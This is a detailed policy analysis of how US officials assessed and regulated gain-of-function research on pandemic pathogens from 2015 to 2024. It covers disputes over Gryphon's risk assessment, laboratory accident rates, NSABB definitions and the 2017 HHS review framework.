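Klotz used the SARS factor because he assumed researchers would handle the modified flu as carefully as SARS. But Gryphon's factors for SARS and pandemic influenza both assume BSL-3, so the threefold difference must come mainly from the viruses or the kind of work people do with them. A bird flu that spreads like human flu is more like pandemic influenza, so 55 is the better answer on Gryphon's numbers. Lipsitch reached about 50 in a letter printed in the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Written Public Comments* (2016), and applied Klotz's 16 to coronaviruses modified to spread more easily.

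Both men kept the 0.4% chance of a pandemic, which is probably too low for a new bird flu because Gryphon calculated it for seasonal flu, to which most people have some immunity. Klotz's case-fatality ratio of 5% could be too high or too low. It is a twelfth of the recorded ratio for H5N1, but some scientists put the true ratio for natural H5N1 at a small fraction of 1%. Klotz pointed out that neither figure is a good guide to the lethality of a laboratory strain that infects people by a different route.

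Klotz's claim of a further 50-fold understatement is much weaker. Gryphon multiplied a 2% chance that an infected worker causes a local outbreak by a 20% chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic, which gives 0.4%. Klotz removed the 2% because he thought a single infected researcher can start a pandemic directly. But a researcher can only start a pandemic by infecting people who infect others in turn, which is a local outbreak. Removing the 2% therefore assumes that every infected worker causes one.

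This leaves a 20% chance of a pandemic from each infection, within the 10% to 30% range that Klotz took from a model of how outbreaks begin. An estimate of 820 deaths might be about right for a virus that nobody is immune to, if the laboratory fails to isolate the worker. That is a reason to think 2% is too low for such a virus, but it depends on evidence about immunity and isolation that Klotz did not provide.

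### Accident records that Gryphon left out

Klotz also complained that Gryphon had ignored the select-agent accident reports and the CDC's 2014 accidents, and had used guesses "well below the empiric rate". Gryphon's rate for a seasonal flu laboratory, 0.15% a year, is close to the select-agent rate of 0.2%. But the infections behind that rate happened at BSL-3, and Gryphon's factors for BSL-3 work reduce its own rate to 0.015% for pandemic influenza and 0.0045% for SARS, which are 13 and 44 times lower than the select-agent rate. The select-agent rate is calculated per organisation, not per laboratory, and comes from infections with bacteria. Even if it is several times too high for a single laboratory, Gryphon's BSL-3 figures would still be well below the corrected rate.

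Gryphon's starting point was weak too, because the team knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years. In a paragraph that Lipsitch helped to write, Klotz explained why flu laboratories might have none on record. Many people with flu have no symptoms. Workers who fall ill will probably assume they caught it elsewhere, and reporting it would mean a time-consuming investigation of an illness that lasts a few days. This explanation is persuasive for seasonal flu but less so for SARS or H5N1, because a positive test in a city with no other cases would clearly point to the laboratory as the source.

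Casagrande had defended the relative approach, arguing that the data were too poor for an absolute estimate and that much of the uncertainty "cancelled out" in a ratio. Two risk specialists disputed parts of this at the National Academies' symposium in March, according to its published summary, *Gain-of-Function Research*. Charles Haas, an environmental engineer at Drexel University, said that data on laboratory safety were "not totally absent", and that using even poor data to bound the risk might have been informative. Adam Finkel of the University of Pennsylvania cautioned that uncertainties rarely cancel out in practice.

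Finkel's warning applies to only some of Gryphon's inputs. An error in the spill rate cancels out when the risks of two viruses are compared, but an error about one particular virus does not, and Lipsitch thought he had found several errors of the second kind.

### Disputed figures for individual viruses

Lipsitch's clearest example was SARS, for which Gryphon had used an R0 of about 1.5, possibly below 1, while the main published estimates were close to 3. Lipsitch thought Gryphon had averaged over phases of the epidemic, including later ones when isolation and quarantine were already slowing the spread. R0 is meant to describe spread before such measures begin.

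By the symposium, Casagrande acknowledged that some estimates put the transmissibility of SARS higher than the assessment had. In that case, he said, making the virus still more transmissible would not affect the risk. The correction raises the estimated risk from natural SARS, so the modified virus looks less alarming by comparison. The ratio between the two can therefore fall even when the estimated absolute risk rises, and a reader who sees only the ratio would miss that increase.

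Two of the other complaints concerned death rates. In a technical annex, Gryphon gave the case-fatality ratio of the 1918 virus as 10% to 20%. Lipsitch traced this to a misread graph, in which most of the values were between 0.5% and 3% of people with symptoms. Because Gryphon used the 1918 virus as its benchmark, an inflated death rate would make modified strains look safer than they are. Casagrande's February presentation gave "up to 5%", which is still higher than most of the values Lipsitch read from the graph.

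Lipsitch quoted Gryphon's fatality ratio for seasonal flu as 0.0001% to 0.00043% of infected people, less than a tenth of what a systematic review had found. Gryphon can't have used those percentages to estimate 40,000 seasonal flu deaths, because that many deaths would have required more than nine billion infections. Perhaps the annex listed proportions but labelled them as percentages, in which case Lipsitch had found a labelling error rather than an underestimate of the risk.

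He was probably also wrong, at least in part, to say that every accident in the model happened inside the original laboratory at its stated biosafety level. Gryphon's archived annex has fault trees for shipping errors and for samples that staff wrongly believed were inactivated.

### The 1918 virus as a yardstick

Lipsitch objected more broadly that Gryphon had assumed research on the 1918 virus was acceptably safe and then measured everything else against it. Gryphon wrote in the draft's opening pages that no gain-of-function experiment was likely to create a strain riskier than the natural 1918 virus. He thought this contradicted the draft's finding about strains that spread like a pandemic virus and kill over 5% of their victims.

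Casagrande replied that readers could use the full text to compare an experiment with any strain they liked, and that the summaries in the final version would include more comparisons. He also asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on modified strains while paying for work on natural strains that posed a greater pandemic risk.

Casagrande's question is a fair challenge to anyone who is comfortable with research on the 1918 virus, but it doesn't show that they should be comfortable with it. The risk analyst Tony Cox told the symposium that accepting a risk because it is smaller than one we already accept is "arbitrary coherence", and a poor basis for decisions about gain-of-function research. Haas said in summing up that people may have accepted a risk in the past without making an informed judgement about it. A funder could be just as consistent by restricting both kinds of work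 as by allowing both.

### Informants with a stake in the answer

Gryphon's staff visited or spoke to investigators at 14 laboratories, most of which did gain-of-function research. According to Lipsitch, more than 80% of the input to the benefit assessment came from scientists who worked with potential pandemic pathogens or from agencies that funded them. About ten of the people interviewed, or 12%, had expressed reservations about the research.

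Researchers can reliably report how often they run a centrifuge, but they are the wrong people to ask how valuable their work is. Stanley Plotkin, a paediatrician and vaccine specialist, reviewed the claimed benefits for the board and rejected most of them. One claim was that these experiments help officials choose strains for pandemic vaccines. Plotkin answered that matching how a virus looks to the immune system matters more for a vaccine than how virulent the virus is.

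Lipsitch argued that Gryphon's own summary listed nearly all the benefits as achievable in other ways. He also checked the mutations that supporters cited as useful discoveries for pandemic surveillance, and found that safer studies had identified all of them, in most cases earlier. At the symposium he accepted that the ferret experiments had newly confirmed that the mutations mattered for transmission, but he still doubted that this improved predictions. The 2009 pandemic virus, the only one that had emerged since sequencing became widespread, lacked what he called perhaps the most important marker, so officials who relied on that marker would have rated the virus low risk.

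This is a reason to trust the benefit assessment less than the parts of the study that rely on measurements. It doesn't prove that the interviews biased the result, because Gryphon also reported alternatives and obstacles that its informants would presumably have preferred to play down.

Corey Meyer, who led the benefit assessment, told the symposium that the risks are immediate, while the benefits come later and depend on many other things. Finkel thought economists' methods for valuing future benefits could handle the delay. Casagrande replied that the daunting part was estimating how likely a discovery was to lead to any public health benefit. Haas agreed that this was highly uncertain but did not think it was a reason to stop trying. He made the same argument about the accident data. It is a reasonable argument, because a funder who declines to estimate the benefits still has to decide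 whether they outweigh the risks.

Deborah Gold, a retired official of California's workplace safety agency, objected to the finding that drug-resistant flu would make a pandemic worse only in wealthy countries, calling it "extremely cynical". The finding is correct as a count of deaths, because resistance makes no difference to people who would not have been treated anyway. But it assumes that poor countries will continue to lack antiviral drugs, and it makes a dangerous experiment look safer because of that shortage. Gold also noted that the assessment focused on pandemics and hardly covered nurses, paramedics and others who might catch a modified virus from a laboratory worker.

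### A report too long to check

The public had less than a month, including Christmas, to comment on the thousand-page draft. Gold wanted at least 90 days. Bill Kojola, a retired safety specialist for the AFL-CIO trade union federation, called the period "absurd". Klotz read only the chapter on accidents and found that it gave no sources for much of its data, including the infection factors he needed for his calculation.

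Some of the sources were in the annexes, and Lipsitch used them to trace the 1918 death rate to a particular graph. But checking that one number meant going from the summary to an annex and then to a published paper, and the infection factors came from combining dozens of such numbers in fault trees.

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist and risk analyst at Carnegie Mellon University who helped plan the symposium, told Undark in 2022 that Gryphon had done a "conscientious job". But he called the result "essentially unauditable" because the analyses were so complex and the report so long. He had doubted from the start that a formal risk analysis was possible, partly because the necessary numbers did not exist, and he worried that the report looked authoritative but gave people no guidance on how to use its figures.

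Casagrande largely agreed about the length. He told Undark that the team's "desire to show all our work undermined us", and that people could find something in the report to support whatever case they wanted to make. He wondered whether two pages on specific risks and benefits would have been better. Two pages would have been easier to read, but anyone who doubted the infection factor of 0.03 would still have needed the fault trees behind it to check it.

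Daniel Rozell, a Stony Brook University researcher who has written a book on science policy and risk analysis, said that people often fail to appreciate how many assumptions a risk analysis contains. Well-informed people can reach entirely different conclusions from the same data. The short estimates also contain assumptions that are easy to miss. Anyone could redo Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2014 calculation in a few minutes, but the calculation doesn't show that a "laboratory" in it is really an organisation, or that the infections were with bacteria. Rozell also suspected that the whole exercise might have been a "fig leaf" for a decision to resume funding, because the policy ended up close to where it had started. But one would also expect that outcome if officials had read the report and found it inconclusive.

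### Human error

Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) argued publicly for better data in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* and disclosed that their client had asked for a measure of absolute risk.

Human error dominated the risk for three reasons. Most routes to infection begin with a person's mistake, such as dropping a tube or slipping with a needle. People also fail more often than equipment. Gryphon estimated that a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. Finally, mistakes after an exposure can turn one infection into many, if the worker panics, says nothing or ignores instructions to isolate.

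Earlier assessments of particular laboratories had either left out human error or used a single failure rate for every kind of mistake. Most of the error rates Gryphon borrowed came from aerospace and nuclear power. Its one set from biology, for animal bites, came from a study of veterinary technicians in Minnesota. It is hard to say which way the use of rates from other industries biases the result. Pilots and reactor operators work under strict supervision, with rehearsed procedures, so they may make fewer mistakes than a graduate student at a bench. But many of them also do more complicated tasks, which may lead to more mistakes.

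Gavin Huntley-Fenner, a consultant on human error, was more optimistic at the symposium. He argued that some relevant data existed, citing a survey of 68 Belgian institutions in which 95% of incidents involved human error. The survey supports Gryphon's view of what causes accidents, but it can't replace the borrowed rates, because calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times people did the same task without a mistake.

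The United States had no national record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and no count of its high-containment laboratories. Ritterson and Casagrande compared this with aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, a few weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. That crew's airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a no-fault system for reporting mistakes, and by 2017 the accident rate was about a third of what it had been in the early 1970s. Better aircraft and training must account for some of that fall. Whatever their share, near misses are worth recording because serious accidents are too rare to reveal much and the small errors that lead to them are common.

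They proposed a similar system for laboratories, along with research on human error, and suggested spending $5 million a year, about 0.1% of NIAID's budget. Many institutions were reluctant to share their records, partly because of critical newspaper coverage and partly because nobody had defined what they should report, so an institution that reported every spill could look more dangerous than one that reported nothing.

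### What later incident records add

Klotz disagreed that there was too little data for an absolute estimate. He used freedom-of-information requests to obtain 187 incident reports that BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories had sent to NIH. *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* compared these with select-agent records up to 2017. Klotz counted only infections that the laboratory had failed to detect or report at the time.

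| | Select-agent records, 2003–2017 | NIH incident reports, 2004–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected or unreported infections | 10 to 14 | 13 |
| Facility-years | 4,067 | 458 to 812 |
| Infections per facility-year | 0.25% to 0.34% | 1.6% to 2.8% |
| Chance of at least one escape from 14 facilities in five years | 16% to 21% | 68% to 87% |

The select-agent figure is close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used in 2014, and it rests on more evidence. With ten infections, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.45%, so the upper end is about four times the lower end instead of nine times. The true interval is somewhat wider, because the ten infections came from only seven incidents. All ten were bacterial, so the longer record still contains no direct evidence about flu.

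The NIH rate is 5 to 12 times higher, and Klotz could only guess why. Four of the 13 infections were latent tuberculosis, which causes no illness and may be easier to catch because it spreads through the air. Laboratories with select agents might also be more careful because the FBI helps enforce the rules. Another likely reason is that Klotz counted facility-years only for the 58 organisations that had reported at least one incident, which makes the rate too high by leaving out any with nothing to report. The choice between the two sets of records now affects the estimate more than the small number of infections in either.

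Klotz used the lower rate. He searched the scientific literature and found 14 facilities worldwide that had worked on the most worrying kinds of flu virus since 2012. Assuming a 15% chance that an escape starts a pandemic, he estimated a 2.5% risk of a pandemic from all 14 over five years. Undark later reported a similar figure of 2.37%. For one facility, he calculated 8,700 expected deaths a year if the virus killed 2% of the people it infected.

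That is about 530 times his figure of 16.4 from 2015, and very little of the increase comes from new data. He replaced Gryphon's infection rate with one 56 times higher, although a nearly identical rate had been available in 2015. He also replaced Gryphon's 0.4% chance of a pandemic with 15%, which is 38 times higher, and used a death toll about a quarter as large. Because the same analyst produced both figures, the gap shows how much the estimate depends on whether one trusts Gryphon's model or the accident records.

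Klotz also calculated 109 expected deaths a year for a virus no deadlier than seasonal flu, by treating an escape as an extra mild flu season with 290,000 deaths. Casagrande had told the February meeting that nobody knows whether an escaped seasonal strain would add to the winter's flu cases or replace some of them. If it replaced them, the expected number of deaths could be close to zero.

An absolute estimate is therefore better supported than it was in 2016, but only for the first of its three factors, the chance of an unnoticed infection. The records suggest that this chance is between 0.1% and 3% a year for a high-containment facility. They provide almost nothing new on how often such an infection spreads or how deadly a modified virus would be. The 2026 list of 70 historical leaks doesn't settle how often infections spread either, because it is biased towards leaks that caused outbreaks.

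Casagrande's team has since begun to measure human error directly, with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The researchers watch people at work in clinics and simulators and record how often they spill things or forget to wash their hands before leaving. The studies were still under way when Undark described them in 2022. The results could replace the rates Gryphon borrowed from other industries, which would improve the estimate of how often workers become infected.

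Such studies will be less help in estimating what happens after a possible exposure. Casagrande said they can't necessarily catch the biggest mistakes, such as a worker ignoring instructions not to work or travel. Fouchier's estimate and Gryphon's both relied partly on workers obeying such instructions.

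## From the assessment to the 2017 funding policy

An NSABB working group finished its first policy proposals only 15 days after the date on Gryphon's thousand-page draft. In its working paper of 23 December, the NSABB Working Group (2015) proposed neither a ban nor a simple return to funding. It wanted agencies to pick out a small class of "studies of concern" and judge each one against seven principles. A study belonged to the class if researchers could reasonably expect it to produce a pathogen with all of these traits:

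- it spreads easily between mammals that stand in for people in experiments;
- it causes severe disease in those mammals;
- it is likely to resist control measures, or to spread better among people than the strains already in circulation.

The group called the government's existing policy frameworks "effective" and thought wholly new ones unnecessary.

### How the definition changed

Two critics objected to the condition about control measures when the full board met in January. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2016), David Relman, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford University, argued that if an experiment makes a pathogen more transmissible, it does not matter whether existing measures could control it. Lipsitch thought the condition made the definition too narrow, because drugs and vaccines reach too few of the world's people to reduce the global risk much.

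The working group then dropped the separate condition. In the NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft dated 6 May, research of concern is work likely to generate a pathogen that is both:

- highly transmissible, and capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people;
- highly virulent, and likely to cause serious illness or death.

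This was a smaller change than it looks, because the meaning of "uncontrollable" still included control measures. In December the group had required that isolation or quarantine be the only ways to control the pathogen. In May it required only that the other options be limited, for example because people had no immunity or the world did not have enough vaccine.

The December version also compared the new pathogen with circulating strains, and the May version did not. *Case Studies to Inform Discussions about Defining and Evaluating GoF Studies* (Meyer, Ritterson and colleagues, 2016) had already used several invented research projects to explore where the boundary would fall. When the board met on 24 May to vote on the draft, Corey Meyer of Gryphon pointed out that adding a fluorescent marker to the SARS virus could count as research of concern, although it makes the virus no more dangerous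 (NSABB, *Meeting Summary*, 2016). The marked virus has a relative risk of 1 but the same absolute risk as the unmodified virus. The board replied that it meant to cover only pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and left individual cases to institutions and funding agencies.

### The findings and the funding principles

The board approved the report unanimously, with minor edits. The report's main finding was that only a small subset of gain-of-function research is risky enough to need extra oversight. Another was that existing US policies could manage many of the risks if institutions followed them properly, but did not cover all research of concern. The other findings were that policy should adapt as evidence accumulates, that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits do not justify their risks, that safety depends on both the federal government and research institutions,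 and that the risks and benefits are international.

By May the word "effective" had disappeared from the finding about existing policies, and the working group wanted a new review before any research of concern received money. A project would have to satisfy all of these principles:

- expert reviewers consider it scientifically worthwhile and likely to have a high impact on its field;
- the pathogen could arise by natural processes;
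- the potential benefits justify the potential risks;
- no safer method could answer the same question equally well;
- the researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents;
- they expect to share the results broadly;
- the type of funding allows continuing oversight;
- the project is ethically justifiable.

The principle about natural processes was new. Relman had proposed in January that nobody should try to make a highly transmissible, highly virulent pathogen that does not exist in nature. The board's version is much weaker, because it allows researchers to make a pathogen that does not exist yet but might evolve naturally. It is also hard to apply. Fouchier and Kawaoka did their experiments partly to learn whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, so a reviewer would have had to judge this before the experiments that were meant to find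 it out.

Among other edits on 24 May, members clarified the principle about safer methods. The draft had been unclear about whether an alternative had to answer the same question as the proposed project or only a similar one, and they chose the same question. This makes the test easier for a risky project to pass, because hardly any other experiment will answer a question as specific as whether a particular bird flu can become transmissible between ferrets. The eight principles do not require the comparison of research portfolios that Lipsitch and Inglesby had proposed.

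### What the board took from Gryphon

The working group called the assessment comprehensive and objective, and relied mainly on its ranking of viral traits. Gryphon had found that greater transmissibility, greater virulence and the ability to evade immunity raised the risk most for coronaviruses, seasonal flu and bird flu. The group treated a 5- to 10-fold increase in risk as substantial, and a twofold increase as too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the data. It also accepted that experiments to make vaccine strains grow faster had clear and unique benefits, and expected vaccine development to fall outside the definition.

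The group gave little weight to Gryphon's result that no modification made pandemic flu much riskier, because the result depended on using the 1918 virus as the benchmark. It was also cautious about the figures for theft and sabotage. Gryphon's model of a malicious release began with one or ten people already infected, and the group saw no way to estimate how likely those first infections were.

The definition does not fully match the ranking. Rocco Casagrande told the board in May that the draft did not necessarily fit Gryphon's findings on evasion of immunity. Gryphon had estimated that a seasonal flu strain would be 20 to 30 times as risky as its parent if people's immune systems no longer recognised it. But such a strain might kill no larger a share of the people it infects than ordinary flu does, so a reviewer could reasonably decide it is not "highly virulent". The working group's list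 of studies without significant risks also included the immune-evasion studies commonly used to choose vaccine strains.

The lack of a numerical threshold for "highly virulent" also matters for pandemic strains. A new virus with the 0.35% case-fatality ratio of the 1957 strain, the riskiest natural flu virus in Gryphon's assessment, would kill about 6 million people if it infected a quarter of the world. It is unclear whether that virus would qualify under the working group's guidance, which refers to "severe disease and/or a high case fatality rate". John Steel, a virologist at Emory University, had asked in January for a quantitative definition of "highly transmissible", but the board did not provide one for transmissibility or virulence.

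The group wrote that the absolute baseline risks of work with natural strains "could not be estimated with any certainty", and acknowledged that this made Gryphon's ratios hard to interpret. It mentioned Gryphon's attempt at an absolute estimate, about one pandemic in 1,700 years from 100 laboratories, only as part of an "admittedly difficult task", and based no recommendation on it.

Yet the group also made a vague judgement about absolute risk, describing the chance of a laboratory pandemic as "low but non-zero". Both Fouchier's figures and his critics' fit that description, since even a 0.1% yearly chance is low in ordinary speech. In January, Casagrande had advised the board not to base policy on absolute estimates, and said people would do better to decide what level of risk was acceptable. The board followed his advice on the estimates but never set an acceptable level of risk.

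### Selgelid's ethical analysis

NIH had also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University, who completed it in December 2015. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, he argued that even a very good risk-benefit assessment might not tell a funder what to do. The data and models would be imperfect, and Gryphon was not going to quantify the benefits. Even with complete figures, people could disagree about how much weight to give each risk and benefit, such as whether scientific knowledge is valuable for its own sake or only for the lives it may save.

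A funder therefore needs a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Selgelid's paper and the working group's drafts covered several of the same rules. To see how these rules differ, suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people and a 1 in 10 chance of producing a discovery that saves 20,000.

- **Maximising expected value** means multiplying each outcome by its probability. The project would save 2,000 lives on average and cost 1,000, so the funder should approve it.
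- **Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of funding the project is 10 million deaths, so the funder should refuse.
- **Maximax** means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. That is 20,000 lives saved and no accident, so the funder should approve.
- **A precautionary approach** means taking reasonable and proportionate measures against any serious risk that is scientifically plausible, even if nobody can estimate its probability. The funder might approve the project only with stricter containment.

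If the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths rise to 10,000 and maximising expected value gives the opposite answer. Maximin and maximax ignore probabilities, so their answers stay the same. The dispute between Fouchier and his critics therefore determines the choice of a funder who maximises expected value, but does not affect one who uses maximin.

The working group thought maximin would block almost any new technology, since nearly everything has some conceivable disastrous outcome. Maximin can also leave the choice unclear, because the worst outcome of refusing a project may be as bad as the worst outcome of approving it if refusal means that a natural pandemic arrives before a vaccine is ready. The group rejected maximax for policy because most people want protection from risks whatever the benefits. It saw some merit in maximising expected value, but thought a strict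 calculation was "probably not possible" for this research.

The group combined several approaches. The definition sets a threshold above which a study gets extra scrutiny, the comparison of risks and benefits resembles an informal expected-value calculation, and the requirement for a capable laboratory is precautionary. The group was most attracted to an adaptive policy, in which officials set rules using the best evidence available, collect data on how they work, and revise them.

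Selgelid did not think a study should have to pass a list of tests. He proposed eight considerations, each of which a study can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- how important the research question is;
- how likely the study is to answer it and produce benefits that outweigh the risks;
- whether the researchers have minimised the risks;
- how manageable the remaining risks are;
- whether the risks and benefits fall fairly on different people;
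- whether the decision reflects the public's values and attitude to risk;
- how good the evidence is;
- how far other countries accept the work.

Together these place a study somewhere on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable. Selgelid preferred this to a single cutoff because a study's strengths and weaknesses can offset each other. A very important study might justify a risk that would be unacceptable in a trivial one. Under a list of necessary conditions, a study that narrowly fails one condition is treated the same as one that fails them all. He told the January meeting that the policy response could also vary by degree, rather than being all or nothing.

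The board kept many of Selgelid's considerations but made its own principles compulsory. This was sensible, because if every weakness can be offset, an enthusiastic reviewer can always find a benefit large enough to excuse poor containment. But several of the principles contain words such as "justified" and "adequately", so reviewers still have to make the trade-offs that Selgelid described, and can do so without explaining them.

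### The two policies of 2017

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* on 9 January 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office. The guidance was not binding, but a federal agency that set up a matching review process could end its own part of the funding pause.

OSTP replaced "research of concern" with the creation, transfer or use of an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The pathogen must have both of the board's traits and result from an increase in transmissibility or virulence. This wording resolves Meyer's objection about the fluorescent marker, but it exempts every natural strain, however dangerous, including the 1957 flu virus. The policy also exempts surveillance and vaccine development.

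OSTP also changed some of the funding principles, as the table shows.

| | Working paper, December 2015 | Board's recommendations, May 2016 | Policies of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific value | Likely to have a "sustained, powerful influence" on the field | High impact on the field | Scientifically sound |
| Relation to nature | No requirement | Pathogen could arise naturally | Pathogen is a "credible source" of a future human pandemic |
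| Results | Shared broadly and legally | Shared broadly | Communicated responsibly |

The required scientific value fell at each stage, from work that could reshape a field to work that is merely sound. The new wording on natural emergence may also be weaker. Taken literally, it covers almost any pathogen that meets the definition, because a pathogen that might escape from a lab is a credible source of a future pandemic. OSTP presumably meant a natural pandemic, but it removed the words that made this clear.

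The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted its own version on 19 December 2017. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) keeps OSTP's definition and eight principles, and sets out who does what:

1. The funding agency arranges the usual scientific review.
2. If it expects the project to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it refers the project to the department.
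3. A departmental group with expertise in areas such as biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health examines the project's risk-benefit analysis and its plan for reducing the risks.
4. The group recommends approval, refusal, or approval with changes to the experiments or the safety measures. It must recommend refusal if the project fails any of the eight criteria.
5. The funding agency makes the final decision and reports it to HHS and OSTP.

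OSTP had encouraged agencies to put the review in an office that did not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work. HHS did so, but the process had a weak point because the funding agency still decided whether to refer a project for review.

Neither policy set up the system for collecting accident data that the board had asked the government to consider. That made an adaptive policy harder, because officials would have little new evidence for revising their view of the risk. OSTP also postponed a decision on privately funded research, which the board had wanted the government to find ways to cover.

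The board's principles, the White House guidance and the HHS framework all require that the risks be "justified" by the benefits, but none gives an acceptable probability of a pandemic or an acceptable number of expected deaths. Two reviewers could therefore apply the criterion correctly and require very different benefits. A reviewer who accepted the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby would need to expect benefits worth 2,000 lives per laboratory-year, while one who accepted Fouchier's figures would need to expect benefits worth less than one life in 20 years.

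When HHS adopted the framework, it announced that the policy ended its funding pause, which had begun three years and two months earlier. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reported the change the same day. In a statement quoted by Feedstuffs, NIH director Francis Collins called the research important for developing countermeasures against rapidly evolving pathogens.

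### Four projects reviewed

The departmental group reviewed only four projects while the framework was in force, according to HHS's *Research Reviews*.

| Referred | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Approved with changes |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Approved with changes |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work refused, the rest funded |
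| 2024 | Not published | Enhanced-pathogen work refused, nothing funded |

The two approved projects had passed scientific review in 2013, but the pause then stopped their gain-of-function funding. Officials let the researchers spend the money on other work in the meantime. The reviewers asked for changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well. NIAID released the funds in 2019, and its support for both projects has since ended. In January 2016, Kawaoka had described to the board a proposal on the same subject as the project on transmissibility in mammals. He said an earlier HHS group had reviewed the proposal and accepted everything except certain experiments.

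HHS gives the titles of the funded projects and refers readers to a public database for grant details. It does not publish the proposals it refused, and its account contains no risk estimate for any of the four. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers used Gryphon's ratios, an absolute estimate or no numbers at all.

Refusals in two of four cases are evidence that the group did not approve projects automatically. But four cases in more than six years are too few to show how strict it was, and the record cannot show whether agencies referred every project that met the definition.

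### Whether the assessment influenced the decision

One view is that the assessment succeeded by directing attention to the few experiments responsible for most of the risk. The funding pause had applied to projects likely to make a pathogen either more harmful or more transmissible, and had affected 18 projects at NIH. The 2017 policies applied only to pathogens that were both harmful and transmissible, and HHS's record of reviews identifies only two of the paused projects. Gryphon's results support this narrower scope, since extra lethality alone does not make H5N1 more likely to cause a pandemic.

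But the board could have arrived at its definition without the thousand-page assessment. Lipsitch and Galvani had described potential pandemic pathogens in nearly the same terms in 2014, before the pause began. Most of the important changes between December and May, such as dropping the separate condition on control measures, followed criticism at public meetings. Some of that criticism came from Gryphon's staff, who successfully asked the board to add near misses to the proposed accident records, but their new points did not come from the risk calculations.

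The more cynical view is that officials had already decided to resume funding and that the assessment was, as Daniel Rozell later suggested, possibly a "fig leaf". Some of the evidence fits this view. The working group had its approach ready within 15 days of Gryphon's draft, and HHS had already reviewed some bird flu experiments case by case under a 2013 policy. Kenneth Berns, a co-chair of the working group, acknowledged in January that NIH had a vested interest in the research continuing. In May the board's chair, Samuel Stanley, urged the government to end the pause as quickly as possible because he feared it was discouraging young scientists.

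The speed is less suspicious than it sounds, because Gryphon had presented its plans to the board in September and the working group had been studying policy and ethics in parallel. The group also made its recommendations stricter over the following five months, which suggests that it wasn't only looking for cover. It withdrew its praise for existing policies, proposed a new review and ruled out pathogens that were highly unlikely to arise in nature. Stanley also wanted a new oversight process to replace the pause, rather than a return to the old rules.

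If Gryphon had estimated one pandemic in 170 years instead of 1,700, every criterion in the 2017 policies could have stayed the same, because none of them refers to a probability. But if it had found that vaccine research was dangerous and had little benefit, the exemption for that research would have been much harder to defend. The assessment could therefore influence which experiments needed a review, but its estimates of absolute risk had no defined role in deciding whether to fund them. Officials may have made up their minds beforehand, but one would expect the same result if they did not trust the estimates.

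## US policy from the 2022 review to the 2026 funding ban

The HHS review group had received three projects when the Covid-19 pandemic began. Arguments about gain-of-function research then became more public and more bitter, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). US agencies had funded studies in Wuhan, where the outbreak began, that altered bat viruses distantly related to the pandemic virus. Some people suspect that the pandemic virus came from a laboratory, while others think it came from animals. The suspicion of a laboratory origin was enough to involve Congress, and later the president, in how risky experiments are approved.

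### The 2023 recommendations

In February 2022, NIH and the White House asked the NSABB to review the 2017 rules and older rules on "dual-use" research, whose results could also help someone build a weapon.

The board was mainly worried about the word "highly" in its earlier definition, which since 2016 had limited special review to pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Covid-19 kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola or smallpox, but it spread so well that it devastated the world. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that the board's draft therefore extended the review to pathogens without a high fatality rate. Under the draft, a virus like the 1957 pandemic strain would be much harder to leave out.

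The board approved its final recommendations in January 2023. They replaced "highly" with "moderately or highly" for both traits and added the condition that the pathogen would severely threaten public health, the health system or national security. The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development. Researchers and their institutions would identify the experiments covered, and a federal department would review them before they were funded. The test was still whether the benefits justified the risks. The recommendations were advice to the government and carried no penalties, and the board did not define "moderately" numerically.

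Lipsitch thought the first draft made "some important advances" but left a lot unaddressed. The board had also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster, a subject that also appears in the 2026 policy.

### The May 2024 policy

The White House turned much of this into a policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It combined rules for dual-use experiments on a list of dangerous agents with rules for "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". These are pathogens that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, and that could then spread uncontrollably and cause moderate or severe disease. Including immune evasion closed a gap that Casagrande had pointed out in 2016.

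Scientists had to identify which of their own projects the policy covered. A committee at their institution checked their judgment and assessed the risks and benefits, and work on enhanced pathogens then went to department-level review. The central test was again whether the potential benefits justified the potential risks. Anyone who broke the rules could lose a grant and eligibility for future federal funding. *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) adds that covered work in seven countries, including China and Russia, would receive no federal money.

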